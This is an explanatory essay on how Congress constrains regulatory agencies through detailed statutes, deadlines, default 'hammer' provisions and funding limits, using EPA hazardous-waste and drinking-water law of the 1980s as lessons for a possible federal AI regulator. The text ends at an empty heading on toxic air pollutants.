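# Controlling an AI Regulator Through Funding Limits and Detailed Statutes: Lessons from Congress and the EPA

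## How can an agency leave its mandate, and what can Congress do about it?

Regulatory agencies in the United States get their powers from Congress. A law creates an agency, or gives an existing one a new task, and the agency's officials then write the binding rules that the law calls for. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates pollution, and the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, both work this way, and a federal regulator for artificial intelligence very probably would too. The officials who write the rules may want something different from the legislators who passed the law. To hold officials to the law's purpose, Congress has relied on writing deadlines and detailed criteria into statutes and on forbidding agencies to spend money on particular rules.

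### Why legislatures delegate

Delegation is the handing over of policy decisions from legislators to officials. Members of Congress lack the expertise, the time and often the foresight to settle every question in a complicated field, as the legal scholars Shapiro and Glicksman (1988) noted in *Congress, the Supreme Court, and the Quiet Revolution in Administrative Law*. Politics comes into it as well. Legislators who agree that the government should regulate, but disagree about how strictly, can all vote for a vague text that leaves the quarrel to the agency. The political scientist Morris Fiorina suggested a less flattering motive, which McNollgast (2007) discuss in *The Political Economy of Law*: members take the credit for the law and leave the agency to take the blame for its costs. (McNollgast is the joint pen name of Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, whose work on the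 control of agencies comes up repeatedly in this field.)

Congress makes a political choice about how much authority to delegate and on what terms. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) illustrates this with military base closures. Many members wanted the savings, but few wanted to lose a base at home. In 1976 Congress began requiring a full environmental impact statement before any closure, and closures stopped for a dozen years. In 1988 it let a twelve-member commission choose the bases but kept control of the terms. The commission could list only bases whose closure would pay for itself within six years, and the secretary of defense had to accept or reject the whole list. An accepted list took effect unless both houses passed a resolution against it, which the president could veto. The commission named 86 bases to close and 54 to realign, and the House overwhelmingly defeated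 a motion to block the list.

Statutory discretion is the freedom a statute leaves an agency to decide whether and how to regulate. Some laws leave almost none. When Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent in 1973, officials only had to calculate the new payments. The Clean Air Act of 1970 left the EPA more discretion, because it required industries to use the "best available control technology" but let the agency decide what "best" meant.

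### Laws, money and rules

Almost anything an agency does depends on two laws. The authorizing statute creates the agency or programme and sets its powers and duties. The Clean Air Act, for example, stays in force until Congress changes it. The appropriations act, which Congress normally passes every year, lets the agency spend money for stated purposes. Without that money, the agency cannot pay anyone to use its powers, but funding alone does not give it a power that its authorizing statute lacks.

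Rulemaking turns a statute's general terms into duties specific enough for a company to violate. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments, and then issues a final rule with reasons that address the evidence. People affected by the rule can sue, and a court can strike it down if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a required step, or acted arbitrarily.

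### Drift and capture

Bureaucratic drift is the movement of an agency's policy away from what the legislature that passed the law intended. An agency can drift by doing too little, such as never issuing a required rule, as well as by regulating something Congress never mentioned. The complaints about the EPA that Shapiro and Glicksman collected from the congressional record of the 1980s were mostly about doing too little. Members charged that the agency failed to act or acted too slowly, and that when it did act, it opened loopholes Congress had never intended.

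Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out a different danger, coalitional drift, in a commentary published with McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989). Coalitional drift is the movement of policy away from the original bargain because later politicians want something else. It can happen even when the agency is perfectly obedient, because the agency follows the president and committees now in office, who are not the people who made the deal.

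A legislature that guards against one kind of drift can expose itself to the other. *A Race for the Regs* (MacDonald and McGrath 2019) notes that, in theory, Congress should delegate more when one party holds both Congress and the presidency, since members then worry less that the president will lead the agency astray. But when that period ends, the broad powers pass to whoever takes office next. MacDonald and McGrath see statutory deadlines as a way to address this problem, because they press the agency to write its rules while the coalition that passed the law still holds office.

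Regulatory capture occurs when a regulated industry deliberately steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A captured agency has often drifted from its mandate, but Congress can also write capture into the agency's procedures. McNollgast give the Consumer Product Safety Commission as an example. Its original procedure made it contract out the writing of safety rules, usually for less money than a rule cost to prepare. The only groups that took part were those willing to cover the shortfall, which were testing organisations sponsored by manufacturers or consumer bodies. In 1981 Congress also required the commission to give trade associations the chance to develop voluntary standards for every problem it identified. Officials who followed these instructions exactly still gave the industry influence, so close congressional control does not protect against this kind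 of capture. McNollgast expect it where a policy matters a great deal to a small group and very little to anyone else.

### Why Congress often cannot undo drift

In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Control* (1987), McCubbins, Noll and Weingast asked how politicians with little time for monitoring could keep officials to the politicians' intentions. Their 1989 article explained why passing another law is a weak way for Congress to correct an agency that has left its mandate. It uses a spatial model, which treats policies as points in space and assumes that each politician prefers the policy closest to his or her own ideal.

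Suppose the strictness of regulation is measured on a scale from 0, meaning no regulation, to 10, the strictest imaginable. The House prefers 3, the Senate 5 and the president 8. There is no regulation at the start, so all three gain from a compromise, and they pass a law that sets it at 5.

Now suppose the president appoints an agency head who prefers 8, and the agency adopts rules at 8. The House and the Senate both want to return to 5. They pass a bill, but the president vetoes it, and policy stays at 8 unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override. The agency can therefore keep its policy even when Congress knows exactly what it has done.

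Any point from 3 to 8 is equally safe, because a move in either direction makes at least one of the three worse off, and each of them can block a bill. The agency can therefore be too lax as well as too strict. If its head prefers 3, it can regulate at 3, and this time the House will refuse to pass a correction.

Outside that range, the three can agree to act, but they will not usually restore their original bargain. Suppose the agency moves policy to 10. The president, whose ideal is 8, likes 6 as much as 10, so Congress can bring policy down to about 6 but no further. An agency head who wanted 10 would anticipate this and stop at 8, where policy would stay. McNollgast add that a possible veto override can lower this limit. If two thirds of each chamber would support pulling policy back as far as 7, but no lower, the highest policy the agency can sustain is 7.

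If the agency writes no rules at all, policy stays at 0, where it was before the law. The House, Senate and president could agree on 5 again, but the law already sets 5, so Congress would still have no way to make the agency act.

Drift does more harm when a policy has more than one dimension, because it can then break up the coalition that passed the law. The 1989 article describes a legislature of three, one of whom, the agenda-setter, controls which bills come to a vote. The agenda-setter and a partner agree on how strict air pollution policy should be and how far it should favour existing factories over new ones. The agency then carries out a different policy. From this new starting point, the best bill the agenda-setter can pass is one that wins over the third member. Both the agenda-setter and the original partner end up worse off than under their first deal.

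This model is simplified, since the agency moves once and the politicians respond once. McCubbins and colleagues concede that repeated dealings allow more complicated patterns. A real agency head, for example, may hold back out of concern for next year's budget. But the model still shows the president's advantage. A president can dismiss the heads of executive agencies and issue orders to them without either chamber's approval, so Congress has more reason than the president to want limits in place before the agency acts.

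Suppose the statute had capped policy at 6 and let affected companies sue. An agency that tried to set policy at 8 would lose in court, and Congress wouldn't need to pass a new bill that the president could veto. The agency would therefore stop at 6. It could still move policy from 5 to 6, because the president would veto any bill to move it back. A cap also does nothing about an agency that stops at 3. Preventing that requires a floor, such as a minimum standard, or a deadline for the rule. Congress also has to know where to set these limits when it writes the law. McCubbins and colleagues think specific legislation is the best solution when the coalition can state its bargain in terms of outcomes, but that it cannot work when the right policy depends on technical knowledge that keeps changing.

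A limitation rider, a clause in an appropriations act that forbids spending on a named activity, works differently. Suppose policy is still at 5, the agency has proposed a rule at 8, and Congress attaches a ban on spending for that rule to an act that funds much of the government. Signing the act means the president gives up three points of policy, while vetoing it saves the rule but delays the funding. If a lapse in funding would hurt the president more than losing those three points, the president signs. The president would be more likely to veto a bill with the same clause if the president could do without that bill.

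### The tools

Congress has several ways to act on an agency, and they differ in whether they need the president's consent at the moment of use.

- It can write deadlines, criteria and default rules into the authorizing statute, and leave the courts to enforce them.
- It can cut an agency's budget, or forbid the agency to spend money on a particular rule.
- Its committees can hold hearings, demand documents and make a political appointee's time in Washington miserable.
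- It can set the procedures an agency must follow, including who may take part and who has to prove what.
- Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996 it can cancel a new rule by a joint resolution, which moves quickly through the Senate but still goes to the president for signature or veto.

When a committee holds few hearings, outsiders can't easily tell whether the agency is obeying or nobody is watching it. McNollgast distinguish "police patrols", in which committees look for trouble themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for a company or campaign group to complain. Waiting takes less work, but it gives the agency some room to depart from what the group wants. If a group wants policy at 5 on some scale, and complaining is worth the effort only when policy is more than one point away, an agency that judges this correctly can set policy at 6 without drawing a complaint.

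Procedures can strongly affect what an agency does. Before 1978, an airline that wanted to fly a new route had to show the Civil Aeronautics Board that service would be inadequate without it, which was close to impossible if another airline already served the route. Congress then required existing carriers to prove that a newcomer would reduce service, and entry became almost unrestricted. The comment process was less effective in at least one case. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy*, a study of Medicare's reform of doctors' fees, found the agency more responsive to physicians who expected to lose money than to those who should have benefited from the new system. If Congress had used the process to favour the winners of the legislative fight, we would expect the opposite.

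Procedures also outlast the people who design them. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, models governments that use AI in their own administration. Standardised review makes violations easier to detect, but in the model it can also help a later, hostile executive learn what reviewers will approve. No one has tested this argument on a regulator of AI companies, but the mechanism does not depend on AI, because a successor can study any clear boundary.

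### The tool that Congress lost

Until 1983 Congress had a stronger tool, the legislative veto. This was a clause in an authorizing statute that let Congress cancel an agency's decision without the president's signature, by a vote of both houses or, in some statutes, just one. A one-house veto would have held the agency in the example to the bargain. If the agency proposed 8, the Senate would vote it down, and policy would stay at 5 whatever the president thought.

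The Supreme Court ended the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration case. Jagdish Chadha had come to the United States as a student and overstayed his visa, and an immigration judge suspended his deportation. In 1975 the House voted to overrule the judge, as immigration law allowed either chamber to do. The Court held that the House had exercised legislative power, which Congress can do only by passing a measure through both chambers and presenting it to the president. The same reasoning applied to legislative vetoes over agency rules.

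Since then, Congress has needed either the president's signature or two thirds of each chamber to cancel a rule, and under those conditions the agency at 8 is safe. The Congressional Review Act kept this requirement. Presidents seldom agree to cancel rules that their own appointees wrote, so the Act matters mostly when a new president inherits a predecessor's recent rules. Congress can hold hearings without the president's signature, but a hearing cannot cancel a rule.

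Detailed statutes and control over funding became more valuable to Congress as a result. With a detailed statute, Congress already has the consent of the current president or a predecessor, which it would otherwise have to seek after the agency had acted. The president's veto is weakest over funding because, as McNollgast point out, a president can use it to hold spending down but not to get more than Congress is willing to give.

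Congress probably did not reason this way at the time. Five years after the decision, Shapiro and Glicksman found that Congress was passing narrower and more specific statutes, especially on the environment. But they attributed the change to other causes, such as members' dissatisfaction with the performance and ideology of the Reagan administration's officials.

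## What did Congress do to the EPA in the 1980s?

Between 1984 and 1988, Congress amended six of the main laws the EPA carries out, and each time it set deadlines for the agency. In several places it also wrote the rule that would apply if the agency did nothing. Members had come to distrust the EPA over about a decade, first because it was slow, and then because they believed its leaders did not want to carry out the laws at all.

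### Slow rules in the 1970s

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) covers hazardous waste from the factory to final disposal. According to an account from the Hoover Institution, Congress gave the EPA great flexibility in designing the programme, and the agency struggled with the task. *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* reports that the EPA did not issue the main hazardous waste rules until 19 May 1980. By 1984 the agency had issued few permits to the facilities that handled the waste.

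The rules also had large gaps. Ottinger (1985), who sat in the House when it passed the 1984 amendments, described them in *Strengthening of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1984*. The EPA had exempted any business that produced less than 1,000 kilograms of hazardous waste a month, which covered 92 percent of the businesses producing it. Companies could mix hazardous waste with oil and burn it in ordinary boilers, because the agency counted this as recycling, and they burned 10 to 15 million tons a year. They could also put drums of liquid waste in landfills as "solids" if they first stirred in cat litter. The agency had added no new wastes to its hazardous list since May 1980 and had granted more than 250 removals.

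Congress had already set the EPA a deadline in 1977, when it gave the agency one year to decide whether to list four air pollutants as hazardous. It did so after a House committee criticised how the agency used its freedom to choose which pollutants and which kinds of factory to regulate. Shapiro and Glicksman cite this as evidence that Congress and the EPA were quarrelling before the Reagan administration, but the detailed statutes of the 1980s followed a much worse quarrel.

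### Burford and the Superfund files

Anne Gorsuch, who became Anne Burford in 1983, was President Reagan's first EPA administrator. She cut the agency's budget by a quarter and its workforce by 20 percent, according to Bunk's *How Reagan's EPA Chief Paved the Way for Trump's Assault*. In February 1982, without notice or public comment, she suspended the ban on putting drums of liquid hazardous waste in landfills. Pressure from Congress and the public brought the ban back after 18 days, but by then thousands of drums had gone into at least three landfills run by Chemical Waste Management. Ottinger points out that a lawyer for that company was Burford's personal consultant at the time.

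The crisis came over Superfund, a $1.6 billion programme that Congress had created in 1980 to clean up abandoned waste dumps and make the companies responsible pay. Two House subcommittees suspected that the big chemical companies were paying less than their share, and asked for the EPA's enforcement files. *Congressional Investigations* (Fisher, 2003) reports that the agency at first had no objection, as long as the files stayed confidential, but that on 30 November 1982 Reagan instructed Gorsuch to withhold documents from open cases. The EPA held back 64 documents.

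On 16 December the House voted 259 to 105 to hold Gorsuch in contempt, with 55 Republicans voting in favor. According to the government's court brief, held in the Reagan Library, this was the first time Congress had held an executive official in contempt. The Justice Department, which had advised her to withhold the documents, declined to prosecute her and sued the House instead. A judge dismissed the suit and urged the two sides to compromise. The administration then let committee members and a few staff see the documents.

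Time's *The investigation of "Wastegate" becomes an elephants' ballet* reported that an EPA audit also could not account for $53.6 million, almost a third of Superfund's 1982 appropriation. Rita Lavelle, who had managed Superfund, received a six-month prison sentence for lying to Congress about it. Prosecutors charged no other EPA official, but more than 20 other top officials left, including Burford, who resigned in March 1983.

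The effect shows in House committee reports of the next few years, one of which concluded that Superfund's whole history proved the EPA could not be trusted to set its own schedule for cleanups. House staff told Ottinger that the 1984 waste bill might have failed in the Senate or at the White House if Reagan had not tried that summer to give Burford another environmental post.

### The budget office

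Members of Congress also blamed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which prepares the president's budget. OMB reviewed agencies' proposed rules under an executive order that Reagan signed in 1981, and members complained that it held up EPA rules because it did not think they were worth their cost. An EPA administrator who disliked regulation could also blame OMB for the delay. In a 1985 survey by two environmental institutes, lawyers, officials and others who worked on environmental policy attributed the growing detail of EPA statutes partly to a wish to limit OMB's role.

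A statutory deadline limits OMB's power to delay a rule because OMB reviews rules under a presidential order, which cannot override a law. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Thomas* (1986), a federal district court held that OMB could not delay EPA rules past a deadline in the 1984 waste amendments. After the ruling, an EPA official who wanted to issue a rule could tell OMB that the law left no time.

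### Two charges and four kinds of statute

Members of Congress accused the EPA of failing to act and of acting against the law's aims, and these problems needed different remedies. In 1985, a Senate committee found that the agency had failed to set standards for most of the contaminants known or expected to be in drinking water. Congress could address that kind of inaction with a deadline. The exemption for small waste producers was an example of the second problem. The agency had issued a rule, but it left out most of the businesses concerned, so Congress had to specify what the rule must contain because another deadline would not have changed it.

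Shapiro and Glicksman built their typology on this difference. They separate the agency's freedom to decide whether to regulate from its freedom to decide how, and combining the two gives four types of statute. The table lists an EPA provision for each type.

| | The EPA decides how | Congress decides how |
|---|---|---|
| The EPA decides whether | Discretionary: under the drinking water law before 1986, the EPA chose which contaminants to regulate and when. | Prescriptive: under the Clean Air Act, the EPA decides whether a pollutant is hazardous. If it is, the act limits what the agency may consider in setting the emission limit. |
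| Congress decides whether | Coercive: the 1984 waste amendments told the EPA to issue permit standards by 1 March 1985 for underground tanks that no one can enter to inspect, but left their content largely open. | Ministerial: the same amendments banned bulk liquid hazardous waste from landfills six months after enactment, with no EPA rule needed. |

One example of a discretionary statute is the law under which the Federal Communications Commission regulates in the "public convenience, interest, or necessity". The drinking water law was narrower, but in 1986 Senator Max Baucus still called it "a discretionary approach" that was not working.

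Some statutes fall between types. A law that sets a deadline and gives moderately specific instructions, for example, is between the coercive and ministerial types. The prescriptive type was rarer than the ministerial in the 1980s. Shapiro and Glicksman suggest this was because, by the time members of Congress had agreed on detailed standards, they also wanted to stop the agency from avoiding those standards by never regulating.

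Each type of statute leaves a different gap in Congress's control. Under a coercive statute, the EPA can meet its deadline with a weak rule. A prescriptive statute has no effect until the agency chooses to use it. A ministerial statute closes both gaps but still relies on the EPA for inspections and prosecutions.

### The 1984 hazardous waste amendments

Reagan signed the *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984* on 8 November, two days after his re-election. Both houses had passed the final bill unanimously. According to the encyclopedia entry *Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, the law contained more than seventy major provisions, over fifty of which required the EPA to act within a year.

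The act's central change was to the default rule for land disposal, which it defined broadly enough to include landfills, waste ponds, waste piles, injection wells, mines and caves. Until then, a company could put a hazardous waste in the ground unless the EPA had a rule against it. Congress now listed wastes and set a deadline for the agency to decide about each group. If the EPA missed a deadline, a ban or restriction took effect automatically. EPA staff called these provisions "hammers".

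| Waste | EPA's deadline | Result if the EPA had not decided |
|---|---|---|
| Certain solvents and dioxin wastes | 8 November 1986 | Ban on land disposal |
| Strong acids, liquids containing cyanides, certain metals or PCBs, and wastes with certain chlorine-type compounds, above set limits | 8 July 1987 | Ban on land disposal |
| All of the above, when injected into deep wells | 8 August 1988 | Ban on deep-well injection |
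| First third of the other listed wastes | 8 August 1988 | Landfills and ponds only under strict conditions |
| Second third | 8 June 1989 | The same conditions |
| All remaining wastes | 8 May 1990 | Ban on land disposal |

The second row shows how specific the text was. It covered, for example, liquid waste with at least 500 milligrams of lead per litre, 20 of mercury or 134 of nickel. The act told the EPA to make these limits stricter where health required it, but gave it no matching power to relax them. The list followed restrictions that California already had, and for the solvents and dioxins the act cited waste codes from the EPA's own regulations and proposals.

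Suppose a metal-plating company disposed of its liquid waste in a pond, and the waste contained 600 milligrams of lead per litre. The EPA had until July 1987 to decide whether a ban was unnecessary to protect health and the environment. Under the act, it could decide this only if someone showed, "to a reasonable degree of certainty", that nothing hazardous would migrate from the site for as long as the waste remained dangerous. If no one did, or the EPA didn't decide in time, using the pond for this waste became illegal.

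The company could also treat its waste, but this option too depended on the EPA. When the agency issued a ban by rule, it also had to specify treatments that would make the waste much less toxic or less likely to spread. A company that treated its waste to that standard could still put the residue in a suitable landfill. If the EPA set no standard, companies lost this option. For many of them, then, the default was worse than almost any rule the agency was likely to write.

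The deadlines for most of the listed wastes came in stages. The EPA had to send Congress a schedule that put the most hazardous, highest-volume wastes first. If it missed the deadline for the first or second third of the wastes, companies could keep putting them in landfills and ponds only if the sites met the new technical standards and the companies had first certified that they had looked for treatment capacity and found no practical alternative. The full ban applied from May 1990 to any waste the EPA had still not ruled on.

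The act also let the EPA postpone a ban by up to two years where the country lacked the capacity to treat the waste safely. The EPA could then give an individual company one more year, renewable once, if the company had a binding contract to build or obtain that capacity. To keep companies from holding on to their waste, the act let them store it only to collect enough for treatment or proper disposal.

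Congress set a milder hammer provision for the small businesses that the EPA had exempted. The agency had until 31 March 1986 to write rules for the more than 130,000 businesses producing between 100 and 1,000 kilograms of waste a month. If it missed the deadline, these businesses would have to send their waste only to facilities in the federal permit system, keep signed shipping records for three years, and report twice a year on shipments that went missing. Congress added that these default requirements were not a judgement about what the standards should be.

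### Standards that hold until the agency replaces them

An interim standard applies from the start and lasts until the agency replaces it, whereas a hammer takes effect only if the agency misses its deadline. The 1984 amendments required new landfills and waste ponds to have at least two liners, and gave the EPA two years to specify how to meet that requirement. Until the EPA did so, a lower liner was acceptable if it consisted of at least three feet of compacted clay or similar material with a permeability of no more than one ten-millionth of a centimetre per second, or about three centimetres a year.

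This suited landfills because operators were constantly building new ones. If the requirement had waited for an EPA rule, every site that opened in the meantime could have escaped it. Builders also got a specific measurement they could use immediately. The EPA faced less pressure to act than it did under a hammer provision, because nothing got stricter when the two years ran out, but its delay no longer left a gap in the law.

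Third, Congress shifted the burden of proof from the EPA to landfill operators. From November 1985, the operator of a hazardous waste landfill could not accept nonhazardous liquids without showing that the only reasonable alternative was another landfill or unlined pond that might contain hazardous waste, and that the liquids would not endanger drinking water. Normally, the EPA would have had to gather evidence that the practice was dangerous before forbidding it.

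### Drinking water, Superfund, asbestos and clean water

Over the next three years Congress applied these methods to other programmes. *Environmental Legislation in the Ninety-Ninth Congress*, an article in *Resources*, described the 1986 laws as continuing the 1984 pattern, in which Congress regulated directly instead of setting broad goals and leaving the details to the EPA.

The Safe Drinking Water Act amendments of 1986 gave the EPA a list of specific contaminants and a schedule for setting limits on them. The agency could replace a few of these with others it thought more deserving. Senator David Durenberger admitted that choosing contaminants was not normally a job for legislators, but thought the programme's history more than justified it. The amendments also banned the use of lead in repairs to public water systems, and set a deadline for the EPA to specify when systems that drew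 on rivers and lakes must filter their water.

Congress treated Superfund in much the same way that year. The new law set deadlines for evaluating dump sites, starting studies of them and beginning cleanup. It also required a list of at least 100 of the hazardous substances most often found at the worst sites. The EPA's five-year timeline of tasks with deadlines ran to five pages. Representative John Dingell warned that very rigid cleanup schedules would be self-defeating and would encourage the kind of misconduct that had crippled the programme.

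Congress included a full hammer for asbestos in schools in its 1986 amendments to the Toxic Substances Control Act. The amendments set deadlines for EPA rules on removing the asbestos and spelled out in detail how schools should do the work if the EPA missed those deadlines.

The 1987 amendments to the Clean Water Act relied more on plain deadlines. They gave the EPA dates by which to set limits on toxic discharges from certain industries, issue rules on storm water permits and identify dangerous pollutants in sewage sludge. Congress left more of the substance to the agency, which puts these provisions closer to the coercive type.

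### Why a hammer changes behaviour

A deadline has some effect even if there is no consequence for missing it. It gives officials a reason to stop collecting evidence and decide, and it lets a committee easily see whether the agency has complied. Campaign groups can also sue. Courts are more willing to find a delay unreasonable when Congress has set a date, and an agency that says it cannot comply has a heavy burden of proof. But judges are uncomfortable managing an agency's workload. Shapiro and Glicksman found that judges usually ask the agency to suggest a new timetable, and that some feel bound to accept it if the agency is acting in good faith. Regulated companies carry on as before in the meantime, so they have a strong reason to encourage delay.

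Suppose again that the strictness of regulation runs from 0 to 10. There is no rule yet, so policy is at 0, where the industry wants it. The agency head wants 3 and Congress wants 6. If the statute contains only a deadline, the agency can miss it and leave policy at 0, perhaps for years. Now suppose Congress adds a hammer at 9 that takes effect if the agency misses the deadline. Both the agency head and the industry would much rather have a rule at 3 than at 9. Companies that used to ask for more studies now have reason to supply data and press the agency to finish. In 1985, Ottinger expected the waste industry to respond this way.

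But in this example Congress still gets 3, because the hammer only makes the agency write a rule, and any rule will satisfy it. To get 6, Congress also has to set a standard that a rule at 3 would fail in court. The 1984 land disposal provisions used the threat of a ban to push the EPA to decide and a test about migration to limit what it could decide.

A hammer is also weak against an agency that likes the default. If the agency head wants 9, doing nothing is the easiest way to get it. Likewise, an environmental organisation that prefers the ban has no reason to help the EPA finish a milder rule. So the default has to be something both the agency and the industry want to avoid, but not so harsh that Congress would have to repeal it if it took effect.

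One hammer provision would have penalized the EPA for missing its deadline by transferring its authority over waste from uranium and thorium mines to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An agency that misses an ordinary deadline usually keeps its power to act.

Hammers also weakened OMB's position. Delaying a rule had spared industry the cost of complying with it, but when a ban would take effect if the rule was late, delay could cost industry more than the rule. Ottinger considered this one of the main advantages of hammers. He also acknowledged that they cannot stop a president from appointing incompetent or hostile administrators, or supply the money or the will to enforce the law.

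### Numbers that Congress might get wrong

Senator Steve Symms of Idaho thought the approach was a mistake. During the final debate on the 1984 amendments, he said their technical requirements might be sensible, but "writing regulations is not our job". He read some of them out and asked whether any senator could explain them. He asked why a landfill's lower liner needed the specified permeability, why steel tanks could not go into certain soils, and why some waste-water ponds had to be rebuilt if they held the water for more than five days.

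His complaint was fairer about some of these numbers than others. The liner and soil figures were interim standards, so if Congress had chosen badly, the EPA could replace them with its own rules. The five-day limit was part of a definition in the statute, so changing it would take another act of Congress, although the EPA could exempt an individual pond that was certain not to leak into groundwater.

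Shapiro and Glicksman see this as a major advantage of both hammers and interim standards. Members of Congress can settle a technical question more easily if they know that the agency can correct their mistakes. A mistake also does less harm, because the agency can act before the default applies or replace it afterwards. Less admirably, a legislator can vote for a popular but unworkable requirement, knowing that the EPA will have to soften it and take the blame.

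Congress took some care in setting the deadlines. Senator John Chafee had the EPA's hazardous waste director, Lee Thomas, sit in while the committees worked on the 1984 bill and testify on the record about whether the timetables were reasonable. Even so, by 1986 Thomas, then head of the agency, was warning that meeting the deadlines might keep it from other essential work, such as making sure that waste sites without permits closed safely. The EPA could correct a technical standard by writing a better one, but it could not reduce the number of deadlines it faced.

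### Statutes, not funding bans

Congress set these limits mainly in authorizing statutes. In the 1980s it wanted to force a reluctant EPA to act, so it mostly did not use limitation riders, which forbid an agency to spend money on particular rules and so can only block them. It would try riders in 1995, when a new majority wanted the agency to do less.

Congress did not match the new duties with generous funding. The 1984 amendments allowed appropriations of up to $70 million for the waste programme's general work in 1985, compared with $80 million for 1982. They also authorised separate sums for underground tanks, grants to states and criminal investigators. All these figures were ceilings, so the amounts Congress later appropriated could be lower.

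The EPA was also less reluctant by then than it had been under Burford. When Reagan signed the amendments, the EPA said that many of them were consistent with work it had already begun, including tighter controls on small waste producers and a ban on putting wastes on land where that was unsafe. But Burford had been gone for only twenty months, and members of Congress did not know who would run the agency next. The statute's deadlines and defaults meant that a later administrator who opposed the programme could not stop it simply by leaving the rules unwritten.

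## Did the detailed environmental mandates work?

The EPA missed most of the deadlines that Congress wrote into environmental law, both before the 1980s and after. It did far better on the land disposal of hazardous waste, where a missed deadline would have triggered a ban. It finished nearly all of its work on toxic air pollutants, though usually late. Congress dropped part of the drinking water schedule after ten years.

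### The record on deadlines

In 1985 the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute published a study of the deadlines in federal environmental laws. They checked which deadlines the responsible parties had met and surveyed lawyers, officials and others who worked with the laws. Lazarus (1991), in *The Tragedy of Distrust in the Implementation of Federal Environmental Law*, reports the main figures. A third of the deadlines allowed six months or less, and 60 percent allowed a year or less. The responsible parties met about 14 percent of all the deadlines, including a little under 15 percent of those in the Clean Air Act and 18 percent of those in the water pollution laws. They met none of the deadlines for reaching a standard of air or water quality.

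The 14 percent covers deadlines for states and companies as well as the EPA, which was responsible for 86 percent of the deadlines. Even if all the deadlines met were the EPA's, the agency met only about 16 percent of its own.

According to Shapiro and Glicksman, the two institutes disagreed with the common complaint that deadlines produce bad rules. The institutes found that the EPA had only rarely sacrificed quality to meet a deadline, because it ignored the deadline or asked for an extension when it needed more time. This is only mildly reassuring, since it doesn't show what the rules would have looked like if the EPA had obeyed. One state official told the institutes that the agency had given up a lot of quality. Lazarus describes a 1990 case in which a federal appeals court sent back the EPA's decision to list six materials as hazardous. The court found the agency's evidence inadequate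 and acknowledged that its own earlier order to act quickly might have been the reason.

Later counts show little improvement. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined 87 deadlines in the 1986 Superfund law for its report *Superfund* (1988). The EPA and the other parties had met, or would probably meet, about half of them. In GAO's *Clean Air Rulemaking* (1995), the EPA acknowledged missing more than 60 percent of the deadlines in the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments.

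Critics of the agency report worse figures. *The EPA's Dereliction of Duty*, a study by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, reviewed more than 1,000 Clean Air Act deadlines and found that the EPA had missed 84 percent, by an average of 4.3 years. Yeatman (2014) found that the EPA completed 196 of 200 duties late in three core clean air programmes between 1993 and 2013. Other agencies miss deadlines too. The R Street Institute (2018) estimated that federal agencies as a whole missed more than 1,400 between 1995 and 2014, over half of those they faced.

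These counts don't show whether deadlines make agencies faster. A rule issued two years late might have taken ten years without a deadline, or might never have been issued. Researchers would have to compare similar rules with and without deadlines, and for a long time they had little data for this. As late as 2008, Gersen and O'Connell noted in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that even basic statistics on how often Congress used deadlines were missing.

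### Hazardous waste

Congress regulated hazardous waste twice, which allows a rough comparison. The 1976 law gave the EPA eighteen months to write its main rules and set no default that would apply if the agency missed the deadline. The EPA met none of its 1978 deadlines. When Illinois sued, a federal judge said in 1979 that a court could do little about an agency that said it could not comply, and suggested that the plaintiffs try the political process.

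The EPA met the land disposal deadlines set in 1984. It issued its rules for solvents and dioxins in November 1986 and its rules for the other groups of waste on schedule, the last in May 1990. It also finished its rules for small waste producers in March 1986, about a week before the default requirements would have applied.

Some of the hammers did take effect. The EPA wrote no limits of its own for liquids containing cyanides or the listed metals, so the statute's ban took effect in July 1987. The agency also set treatment standards for only some of the wastes in the first two thirds of its list, and until 1990 companies could put the rest in landfills and ponds only under the statute's interim conditions. In both cases the statute restricted disposal even though the EPA had not finished a rule, which the 1976 law could not have done.

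Under the 1984 amendments, the EPA met the deadlines that had hammers, which are defaults that take effect if the agency is late. It missed the 1 March 1985 deadline for underground tank permit standards, which had no hammer, although the statute, the agency and the budget office were the same. The rule was still under review at OMB months later, and the Environmental Defense Fund had to win its 1986 lawsuit to get a new deadline.

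The hammers probably deserve much of the credit, but not all of it. In 1976 the EPA had started from nothing, but by 1984 it had several years' experience with hazardous waste, a new administrator and some of the work already under way. The committees had also asked its waste director whether the timetables were realistic. Meeting a deadline proves only that a rule exists. It doesn't show how much waste stayed out of the ground or whether the rule was worth what it cost. The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the 1984 amendments at $3 billion to $7 billion a year.

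### Drinking water

Before 1986 the EPA had set limits for about two dozen drinking water contaminants. That year's amendments listed 83, including many it had already regulated, and gave the agency three years to set standards for all of them. After that it had to regulate 25 more every three years, indefinitely.

The list of 83 named contaminants produced results, though slowly. By the end of 1992 the EPA had set standards for most of them and was still working on arsenic, radon and several other radioactive contaminants. It made almost no progress on the requirement to keep adding standards, 25 at a time. The first 25 were due in January 1991 and another 25 in January 1994, but the EPA had issued neither set when Congress repealed the requirement in 1996.

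The list of chemicals lasted and the quota did not, partly because legislators who list a chemical have at least some reason to think it is dangerous, while a quota of 25 applies whether or not 25 more contaminants are worth regulating. Every new standard also requires thousands of water systems, many in small towns, to test for another substance. States and water suppliers complained about the expense, and Congress came to agree with them.

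The 1996 amendments require the EPA to decide every five years whether to regulate at least five contaminants from a list of candidates, but it can decide that none of them needs a limit. The deadline therefore applies to the decision and no longer to the rule, which gave the EPA back some of the discretion that Congress had removed in 1986. The EPA set no limit for any contaminant chosen through this process until April 2024, when it issued standards for several PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals.

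The EPA may have regulated so little in twenty-eight years because it neglected real dangers, or because the other candidates did not need limits. Congress can't easily tell which, because an agency that keeps deciding against regulation is obeying the law. Under the quota, anyone could see that the EPA was falling short, but that was not evidence that anyone's water was unsafe.

### Toxic air pollutants

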